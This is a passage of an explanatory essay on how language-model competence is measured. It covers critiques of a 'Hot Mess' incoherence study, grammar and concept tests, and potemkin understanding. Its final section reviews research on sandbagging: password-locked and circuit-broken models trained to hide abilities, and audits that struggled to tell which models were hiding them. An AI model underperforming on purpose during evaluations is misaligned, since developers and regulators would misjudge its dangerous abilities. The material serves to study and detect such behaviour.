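In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the word "incoherence" suggests far more than the study measured. A model can become more incoherent by the study's definition even as its bias and variance both fall. If its squared bias falls from 40 to 5 and its variance from 20 to 15, the random share of its error rises from 33% to 75%. One of the study's contributors conceded in a reply that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample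 error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, defended the approach by arguing that measured trends predict the errors of future systems better than thought experiments do. Even if they do, a trend in this ratio doesn't show how often or how badly a system will fail.

The measure also classifies some errors oddly. If a model gives each of four options a probability of 25% in every run, all of its error counts as systematic because its probabilities never vary, even though it favours no wrong answer.

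Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, offers a different explanation for the effect of reasoning length. A short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a long one can support almost any of them. The variation would then come from the questions, not from anything that goes wrong as the model reasons. The study's results give some reason to doubt that length itself causes the variation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the random share fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. More likely, a model that is unsure reasons longer and also answers less consistently.

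### What repeated runs reveal about mechanism

Evidence from conversations and long replies shows that a model can make random errors because it lacks a sound procedure, and systematic errors even when it has one.

In conversation, most of the drop in performance came from variation between runs, but a consistent error could produce that variation. If a model always fills in missing details too early, it will guess differently in different runs and get different wrong answers, so its results would look like noise even though it made the same kind of mistake every time. The 2,000-word limit, by contrast, was a very consistent failure, but 6,000 training examples removed it.

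Averaging reduces random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers over several runs, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while the bias stayed the same. Mathematically, averaging has this effect whatever causes the variation, so it can improve answers but can't identify the cause.

A third post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests changing the context instead. If a model fails because it has lost track of something it read earlier, repeating that information just before the decision should correct it. If it never asked for information it needed, a prompt to ask should help. The conversation experiments included a version of the first test, in which repeating all the facts at the end recovered about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost.

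Researchers could help explain the other half by repeating runs from partway through a conversation. They could take a conversation that ended badly, cut it off just before the model's first full answer, and continue it many times from there, then do the same from just after that answer. If most continuations succeed from the earlier point and fail from the later one, the early answer caused the failure. If they fail about equally often from both points, the cause is something else.

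## Judging grammar and applying concepts

Two tests of the same knowledge can give different results, even when both are short. In grammar, models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities a model assigns to sentences than when they ask it which sentence is right. With concepts such as "haiku", a model may explain the idea correctly and then misapply it. Some researchers take the grammar results as evidence of hidden competence, while others take the concept results as evidence that the competence is only apparent. Which interpretation is right depends on what each test measures.

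### Asking a question or reading the probabilities

Multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that follows English agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Researchers can read these probabilities directly if they have access to them, or they can quote the words in a prompt and ask the model what comes next.

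*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares prompting a model for an answer with reading the probabilities it assigns to words, using three small Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose between a plausible and an implausible ending ("The archer released the" followed by "arrow" or "interview"), judge single sentences, and choose the better of two sentences. Reading the probabilities nearly always gave the best results. Prompted answers agreed less with the probabilities as the task and its wording moved further from next-word prediction.

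Asking a model which of two numbered sentences is better can hide its knowledge of grammar. Suppose that knowledge favours the better sentence by three to one, but the model also has a bias towards the answer "1" over "2" of ten to one. It will answer "1" whichever sentence comes first. Hu and Levy averaged over both orders, so this model would score 50%, the same as a model that knows no grammar.

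They conclude that a wrong answer to such a question doesn't prove that a model lacks a grammatical generalisation. Their prompts contained no worked examples, and including some might have narrowed the gap. They also left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for its chat models. Outside researchers can test such models only by prompting them.

### Harder formats and smaller models

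Developmental psychologists have long argued over whether young children fail a task because they lack the ability it tests or because the task also demands something else. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) expected these extra demands to hurt weaker models more, just as they hurt younger children more. Hu and Frank distinguish such demands from difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum more difficult, whereas turning it into a word problem adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

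They tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared the models' answers to prompts with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. For number-pattern analogies and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing from a fixed set. The harder format (answering a prompt or writing an answer) generally lowered scores, and it lowered them more in smaller models. This relationship with size was clear for analogies and word prediction, only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046) and not significant for the trick questions. When they tested one model at ten points during its training, its ability showed up earlier in the easier format.

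An ability that seems to appear at a certain model size may therefore have been present in smaller models that couldn't handle the format. All 13 were base models without chat training, so the gaps may be much larger or smaller in current chatbots.

An easier test format can also overstate a model's ability. In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the right answer is $1.50. The easier test only checked whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability, but they gave much higher probabilities to other wrong answers, so they could pass this test without being able to solve the problem.

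### Katzir's objection

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi claimed that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Katzir replied in 2023 that they are poor theories of human linguistic cognition, partly because of how ChatGPT answered when he asked it to compare two sentences. He also rejected the defence that such models might know more than they show, writing that "when they fail it is their competence that is at fault" (quoted in Hu and Levy). People who stumble over a sentence can recover if they have more time, but he held that more time does not help a language model.

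Hu and Levy take him to mean that a network always computes the same probabilities from the same text, so nothing can interfere when it applies what it has learned. They answer that the distinction between competence and performance could apply to a model in another way, with the probabilities it gives to sentences as its competence and its replies to questions as its performance. They add that a model can correct its mistakes when the prompt includes examples or when it can reason before answering.

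The better reply to Katzir is that visible reasoning gives a model extra time, and this greatly improved GPT-4.1's answers to small scheduling problems. It also doesn't matter that the network always computes the same result, because a calculator with a broken display may show the same wrong digit every time even though its arithmetic is sound.

Equating competence with sentence probabilities is harder to defend. Both tests use next-token probabilities from the same network, but one presents a sentence on its own and the other a question. A sentence's probability also depends on its topic and on how common its words are, so researchers compare sentences that differ in only one respect.

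Even then, a model may choose correctly for the wrong reason. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes a check by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues, who replaced the content words of sentences with random ones to produce grammatical nonsense like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". An older type of network still chose the right verb almost as often, so it wasn't just relying on familiar combinations of words. Reading the probabilities can also expose a shortcut. In another study Millière describes, GPT-2 did no better than chance at matching words such as "himself" to the right noun in certain sentences, because it tended to pick the nearest one.

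### Nested sentences

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". Many linguists regard the ability to put one clause inside another like this as central to human language. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2 on such sentences by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong verbs.

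Without the words "near the cabinet", the models almost always chose the right inner verb. With a phrase like this added, all four did worse than chance when the inner subject was singular and the other nouns were plural, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds". Scores below chance mean that the models consistently preferred the wrong verb, "hold", rather than guessing. Matching the verb to the nearest noun would only partly explain this, because it should cause just as much trouble in "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", where the models did not fall below chance. The models also had a general bias towards plural verbs, so the failure probably came from both causes.

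The comparison with people came from an earlier Italian study by several of the same researchers, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also found the inner verb difficult but did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers fall short in processing recursive structure.

In 2023, Andrew Lampinen objected that the comparison was unfair because the people had received instructions, examples and feedback, while the models had received none. According to Millière, Lampinen put several example sentences before each test sentence and found that Chinchilla, a much larger model than GPT-2, did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results and found that, even after training, people were close to chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

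Lampinen changed the model as well as the prompt, but size alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. GPT-3, which is also much larger than GPT-2, did no better than chance in the same condition without examples. Chinchilla may have learned from the examples what kind of sentence to expect, or it may have picked up a pattern, such as matching the first verb to the second noun. Training could have helped people in either way too. The result removes the evidence that people are better at these sentences, but it doesn't show that the model or the people apply a general rule for nesting.

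It also weakens Hu and Levy's proposal that a model's competence can be measured by reading its probabilities directly. Lakretz and colleagues had already read the probabilities that way. If a few examples can raise a model's score on this test, the probabilities of sentences on their own can also fail to show an ability.

### Analogies with a shuffled alphabet

The dispute about letter-string analogies was also about how much help a fair test should give. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell kept the same kinds of rule but changed the order of the alphabet. In an alphabet that begins "m t a r e k o s", if "m t a r" becomes "m t a e", then "a r e k" should become "a r e o". The last letter still moves one place forward, but the solver has to find each letter in an unfamiliar list.

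People, unlike the models, continued to do well with the shuffled alphabets. Webb's group replied that counting was the obstacle, and showed that GPT-4 could solve the new problems when allowed to write and run code. This is good evidence as long as the code only finds positions and the model still has to work out the relationship between the strings.

However, Lewis and Mitchell's claim was about how general the ability is, and people needed no code. Both sides can be right, because GPT-4 could identify the relationship but couldn't reliably apply it to an unfamiliar order by itself. Whether it lacks a general ability to draw analogies depends on whether that ability includes keeping track of the order.

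### Correct definitions and wrong examples

The grammar studies found that explicit questions can understate what a model can do. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that such questions can also overstate it. GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB poem rhymes its first line with its third and its second with its fourth. But when asked to complete such a poem, it supplied "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out", even though it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme when asked afterward.

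Their argument starts with why exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, so a few good questions can rule out every misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and asking for a definition will reveal the mistake.

To make this precise, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

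if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers everything in S correctly but its interpretation differs from f* outside S. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing an exam designed for people doesn't establish that a model understands the subject.

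Mancoridis and colleagues measured this in two ways. In the first, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, it also had to classify examples of the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

The second procedure had models check their own work. In a preliminary test, a model wrote an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether the example fit the concept. In the main test, a model that had correctly answered a question from a standard exam wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong.

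For tasks where guessing would be right half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate, so a rate of 1 means no better than guessing. The table shows their averages and the ordinary error rates.

| Test | Published rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognising its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
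| Grading its own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

### Objections to the Potemkin results

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues has no human results for comparison. The objection is serious because the study's argument depends on people not making such mistakes. The study does include examples that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to get wrong. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then offered 4 as the missing side of a triangle with sides 7 and 2. But a few clear cases don't show how often people would make such mistakes across the whole set of tasks.

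Many of the tasks required more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to fill a three-by-three payoff table so that it had a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, which nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off. It might also have to use each number only once. A model could understand what Pareto-optimal means and still fail to build the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of its game-theory writing tasks but only 18% of those in psychology, though these figures are rough because each model wrote only one example per concept. Haiku and rhymes also require knowing how words sound, which tokens don't show.

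Some of the apparent errors may not be errors. To test classification in psychology, the researchers asked whether Reddit posts showed biases such as catastrophising, and treated the majority view of three psychologists as correct. A model that gave the same answer as a dissenting psychologist would be marked wrong.

The researchers describe the self-grading result as a lower bound on potemkins, because any disagreement means that the model made a mistake either in answering or in grading. But a mistake may be a careless slip rather than a sign of a misunderstood concept, so the result is a lower bound only on mistakes. Leniency could also explain much of the result. A model that approved every answer would have an error rate of 50%, because it would misgrade all the deliberately wrong ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate was 43%.

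On the two self-checking tests, o3-mini failed to recognise only 1.5% of its own examples but misgraded 33% of its answers. These results should be more similar if both tests measure whether a model's concepts are coherent. The LessWrong post reports the same discrepancy in other reasoning models, without an explanation for it.

The study's strongest result is that a correct definition was a poor predictor of correct use. Models that had defined a concept correctly answered all ten further classification questions correctly for only 19% of concepts. This rose to 40% when the researchers also required four correct classifications beforehand. These figures understate accuracy per question, which was about 85% and 91% by the p^n formula, because one mistake in ten counts as a failure.

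### The gap in newer models

The models in the Potemkin study date from 2024 and early 2025, but later work has found similar gaps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can identify what a character in a story knows or believes and then use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. In one set of stories, a Llama model identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but applied it correctly only 27.5% of the time. In a second set, the gaps were at most 8.5 percentage points, and in a third, a Qwen model did better at one kind of application than at identification. Changing how the models answered closed part of the gap, so at least some of these failures don't come from a missing ability.

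A model can also understand a concept but apply too strict a standard. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models whether definitions of software terms were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best but still failed on at least a quarter of the terms. Most models that rejected a correct definition invented a fault in it. GPT-5.2 usually reasoned accurately about the definition but rejected it for not meeting a standard stricter than correctness. If its verdicts had matched its accurate reasoning, it would have done about as well as Claude Opus 4.6. Both kinds of error produce the same wrong verdict, so they can only be distinguished by reading the model's written reasoning.

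### Explaining a method without carrying it out

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) attributes such gaps to the design of language models. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly explained how to compare decimals, but when asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 is larger. Zhang calls this "computational split-brain syndrome" and traces it to three causes. First, each token's internal representation mixes its meanings from many contexts, so "9.11" is represented as a date as well as a number. Second, the network stores patterns instead of computing results. Third, training to predict the next token does not connect describing a method with using it.

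Claude Sonnet 4's explanation does not fit the third claim well. To illustrate the method, the model worked through the same two numbers and correctly concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. It could therefore compare the numbers when it had written out the steps, which suggests that the description did guide the calculation.

Zhang looked for separate internal pathways by writing each of 250 arithmetic problems as an explanation of the method, as an equation and as a short story that included the result. In Llama 2 7B, the activations for explanations formed separate clusters from those for equations and stories, which were closer to each other. But explanations differ from equations in wording and style, so they would probably form separate clusters even in a model that used the explained method to calculate. Activation patching would be a better test. If replacing the activations for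 an explanation with those for a different method changed the model's calculation, then explanation and calculation would be connected.

Zhang also measured how similar each layer's activations were to the final output. The similarity rose gradually from about 0.07 to 0.48 for both multiplication and addition. Zhang takes this as evidence that the network assembles patterns instead of computing, but a network that carried out an algorithm over several layers could produce the same gradual rise.

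The theoretical argument for the second claim also has a gap. Zhang says that attention can only average the codes of the tokens it has seen, so it can't point towards a new answer such as "3354". But attention in a transformer first multiplies those codes by learned matrices, which can turn them in new directions. Zhang's claim that these networks can't multiply arbitrary numbers exactly in a single forward pass is better supported. That limit doesn't apply to visible reasoning, which Zhang explicitly excludes from the analysis.

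Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it did an addition is better evidence that a model's explanation can differ from its actual calculation. But the model got the sum right, so a model can describe its method falsely and still be able to do the task.

Zhang's paper also discusses the "reversal curse", in which a model answers questions about a fact more reliably in one direction than in the other. In a study by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name her son. GPT-4 could have understood what a mother is and still failed to recall a name because it had mostly seen the fact stated in one direction, so these failures don't show that it lacked the concept.

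### Which test measures competence

Using whichever test gives the higher score would treat the small models that favoured the right answer to the trick question as able to solve it, though they weren't. It would also treat a model that can recite the definition of a haiku as able to write one. Using the lower score would underestimate some models, since one that always answers "1" would appear to have no grammatical ability.

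Whether to measure competence by sentence probabilities or by answers to questions therefore depends on the ability being tested. Comparing probabilities is the better test of whether a model distinguishes "is" from "are", because answering a question about the sentences is a separate skill. That skill is part of helping someone correct an essay, so a test of that ability should include such questions. Understanding a concept, in the ordinary sense, includes both defining it and applying it, so a model that can do only one understands the concept only in part.

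Researchers can check a test by how well it predicts other uses of the same knowledge. They could see whether a model's verb probabilities or its answers to direct questions about grammar better predict the mistakes in its own writing. In an open model, they could also use activation patching to change whether the network represents a subject as singular or plural. If this changed both the verb probabilities and the answer, the two tests would draw on the same knowledge. If it changed only the probabilities, the model would have the information but fail to use it when answering.

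## Models trained to fail at what they can do

It is hard to tell which test measures a model's competence without an independent way of knowing what the model can do. Some researchers get around this by taking a model with an ability they have measured, training it to perform badly, and then seeing which methods restore the ability.

### An ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", which contains no hint about the solution.

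After this training, a model does well when given the password and about as badly as the weaker model when not given it. The researchers can therefore measure the hidden ability directly and compare it with what other methods recover.

The researchers password-locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing programs, solving maths problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. They also locked small networks on a fifth, artificial task, which was to apply a series of simple functions to a row of digits. They then trained the locked models further on good answers, without the password.

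When the task required a long answer, training on a single example often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

How much the locked models recovered depended heavily on the training examples. On the task of explaining mistakes, they never got back to their password level when trained on reference explanations, but came very close when trained on answers from the strong model whose behaviour they had originally learned. They therefore had the ability all along, and the reference explanations were probably hard for them to imitate. Examples from Llama 7B, which makes many mistakes, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but not to their password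 level, however many examples they received.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no examples. It often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right. Models trained to imitate a very weak model at maths produced few correct solutions to reward, so they recovered much less of their ability.

These locks may be unusually easy to undo, because the researchers added them at the end of training. In the artificial task, networks that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The locking also gave the models practice at the hidden task, because it trained them to answer correctly for MMLU, and otherwise to copy the answers of a model specially trained for the task, whenever the password was present. An ability that a model picked up without such targeted practice may be harder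 to bring out.

### Prompting compared with further training

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared ways of recovering hidden abilities. It used password-locked models and a harder variant, circuit-broken models, in which training also diverts the internal activations when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter's group found that prompting and further training could both work, but only further training recovered the ability to write code.

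Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues found less clear-cut results in their November 2026 comparison, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They tested locked models and ordinary models instructed to answer wrongly, and either put five worked examples in the prompt or trained the model on a small number of correct answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with training that adjusted only a small number of parameters. Scores are comparable only within a row.

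| Model | Reason for failing | Five examples in the prompt | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base | Password lock | 57.8% | 39.2% |
| Mistral, chat | Password lock | 51.4% | 21.5% |
| Mistral, base | Circuit-breaking | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| Mistral, chat | Circuit-breaking | 28.1% | 34.0% |
| Mistral 24B | Instruction | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Instruction | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction | 51.3% | 60.1% |
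| Llama 3.3 70B | Instruction | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Neither method is reliably better. The examples in the prompt lowered Mistral 24B's score, which was 24% without them. Training results also varied widely between runs. When Niyigaba and colleagues trained all of Qwen3-32B's parameters, it averaged 63.6%, plus or minus about 19 points. An evaluator who tried one method once could easily have missed an ability the model had.

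Training worked surprisingly poorly on the password-locked models, given how well it had worked in 2024. The training settings may explain this, since Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results by repeating a few examples many times.

Le and colleagues recovered hidden abilities without training. They compared a model's activations in its locked and unlocked states, found the direction in which the two differed, and set the activations along that direction to their unlocked value. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while a random change recovered none. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers, and the result is unusually clear evidence that the ability was already in the network.

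Le and colleagues found the unlocked value for these models using runs with the password, which an evaluator facing an unfamiliar model wouldn't have. The method failed on circuit-broken models.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

If a model's score rises from 20% to 70% after further training, the training may have revealed an ability or taught one. The 6,000 long examples that got models to write longer replies could have done either. A model with a hidden ability and a model with none can score the same before training, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*.

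In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave a team of investigators five models and asked which were sandbagging, meaning that they hid an ability during tests. Two of the five were. Using prompts, transcripts and probes, the investigators classified only one model correctly and suspected all three honest ones. Different prompts helped different models whether or not they were sandbagging, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart.

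Training on a single correct example fully restored the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. But it also raised one honest model's score by ten points on a set of hard science questions. At noughts and crosses, most of the models became nearly perfect after seeing one winning game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the winner's moves from that game.

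One of the sandbagging models improved by about 35 points on a set of computer security tasks after training, but by only 13 when given its password. Either the training taught it something new or the password didn't bring out everything it could do. Someone who treated the whole gain from training as hidden ability might have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

To tell whether training revealed a hidden ability or taught a new one, researchers need a control model that never had the ability and receives exactly the same training. Suppose the control's score rises from 20% to 25% while the suspect model's rises from 20% to 70%. Learning during training then explains about five points of the suspect model's gain. If the control also reaches 70%, the suspect model's improvement is not evidence of a hidden ability.

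The control should otherwise be as similar to the suspected model as possible. A much smaller control might improve less because it learns more slowly, and the suspected model's larger improvement could then be mistaken for hidden ability. A close match is hard to find for a large model trained on much of the web, but easy to build when the task is artificial.

As another check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers. Those answers shouldn't teach a model to do better, yet scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Training can apparently partly unlock a model even when the examples are poor. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

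Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much a model has to learn. Before each training example, they record how badly the model predicts the answer, in bits. They subtract the average error of the finished model on new examples and add up the differences:

excess description length = Σ (error before training on the example − final average error)

For example, suppose two models start by guessing among four options, which gives an error of 2 bits per question, and end with an average error of 0.2 bits. One improves after three examples and the other after 500. Before improving, the first accumulates 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 bits of error above its final level, and the second accumulates 500 × 1.8 = 900 bits. A total as small as 5.4 bits suggests that the examples mainly showed the model which ability to use.

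Other findings fit this idea. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example can bring out much of a model's best performance if the model already has the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap. According to *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), models learned medical codes more accurately if they had shown some knowledge of them beforehand.

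Fast learning doesn't prove that a model already had an ability, because some things are easy to learn. The models that copied a winning game of noughts and crosses also needed only one example. A control would show this by learning the game just as quickly.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line in another way. They say that training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour more likely that the model could already produce within a practical number of attempts. It creates one if it brings new behaviour within reach. For reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, they derive a formula that amounts to

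new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

where the odds compare a right answer with a wrong one, d is the difference in their rewards, and β sets how strongly training holds the model back. Suppose a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, and d is 1. If β is 0.2, its success rate rises to 13%. If β is 0.1, it rises to 96%. A huge improvement can therefore come entirely from behaviour that the model already produced occasionally. If the right answer had appeared once in a trillion attempts, the same training would have made no noticeable difference.

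Researchers can apply this distinction by sampling many answers before training, but the result depends on their prompts. A locked model may routinely solve a hard problem when the prompt includes its password and almost never solve it otherwise.

### What a model would do if it tried

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin define an ability by what a model would reliably do if it tried. On their account, a model can add if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably gets sums right when it tries to add. A model counts as trying to add, whether or not it has intentions, if this is the best explanation of its output. Its answer should change when the numbers change, but not when only the wording does. A model told to answer "57" to everything gets 23 + 34 right without trying to add, so its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

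By the same reasoning, a failure counts against an ability only if the model tried. Testers should set aside answers that weren't attempts and repeat the test under other conditions. This would exclude the empty list from the model that called a triangulation infeasible, as well as the Tower of Hanoi runs that models abandoned. But if a model tries only on a narrow range of questions, its successes there are weak evidence of a general ability.

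Password-locked models are a difficult case for the behavioural test. Without the password, they imitate a weaker model that was attempting the problems, so their wrong answers may well pass as honest attempts. The definition still correctly counts them as able to solve the problems, because they succeed under at least one condition, when given the password. But an evaluator who doesn't know the password may never find that condition. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not show what a model is trying to do, and that researchers may have to look inside it.

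They also treat a model that has had further training as a new model, so its success doesn't strictly count as the original model's. But if the training took very little computation, they take the success as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability.

### Failed tests as evidence of safety

Developers test their models for dangerous abilities and may cite a failure as evidence that a model is safe to release. This argument depends on the model lacking the ability, so developers have to rule out other explanations for the failure. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to do this. Developers can prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't had the usual training to refuse harmful requests, or they can train the model on the dangerous task itself.

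The difference between revealing an ability and teaching it matters less if people will be able to train the model themselves, because an ability that takes ten examples to teach is then nearly as worrying as one the model already had. If people can only send the model prompts, the risk depends on whether some prompt could bring the ability out.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train a model on examples of the test task to remove any sandbagging. Without a control, developers may overestimate what the original model could do, but for a safety decision that is more cautious than underestimating it. They do need the control if they want to claim that the model was hiding something.

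A failure after further training is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failure after prompting alone, but how strong depends on the quality of the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after training it on examples from an earlier Claude. Their results with Llama 7B suggest that such examples can leave a model performing well below its real level. The problem gets worse if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the examples. These tests also don't show what the model could do with more tools or much more extensive training.

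Developers could make a failed test for a dangerous ability more convincing by checking their elicitation procedure on an ability they know the model has. They could train a copy of the model to fail at a harmless skill of similar difficulty, then report how much of that skill the procedure recovers. If it recovers only 40%, failing the dangerous task is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Recovering 95% would be much more reassuring, though less so for ordinary failures than for deliberate ones, because an ability that nobody has suppressed on purpose may take many more examples to bring out.
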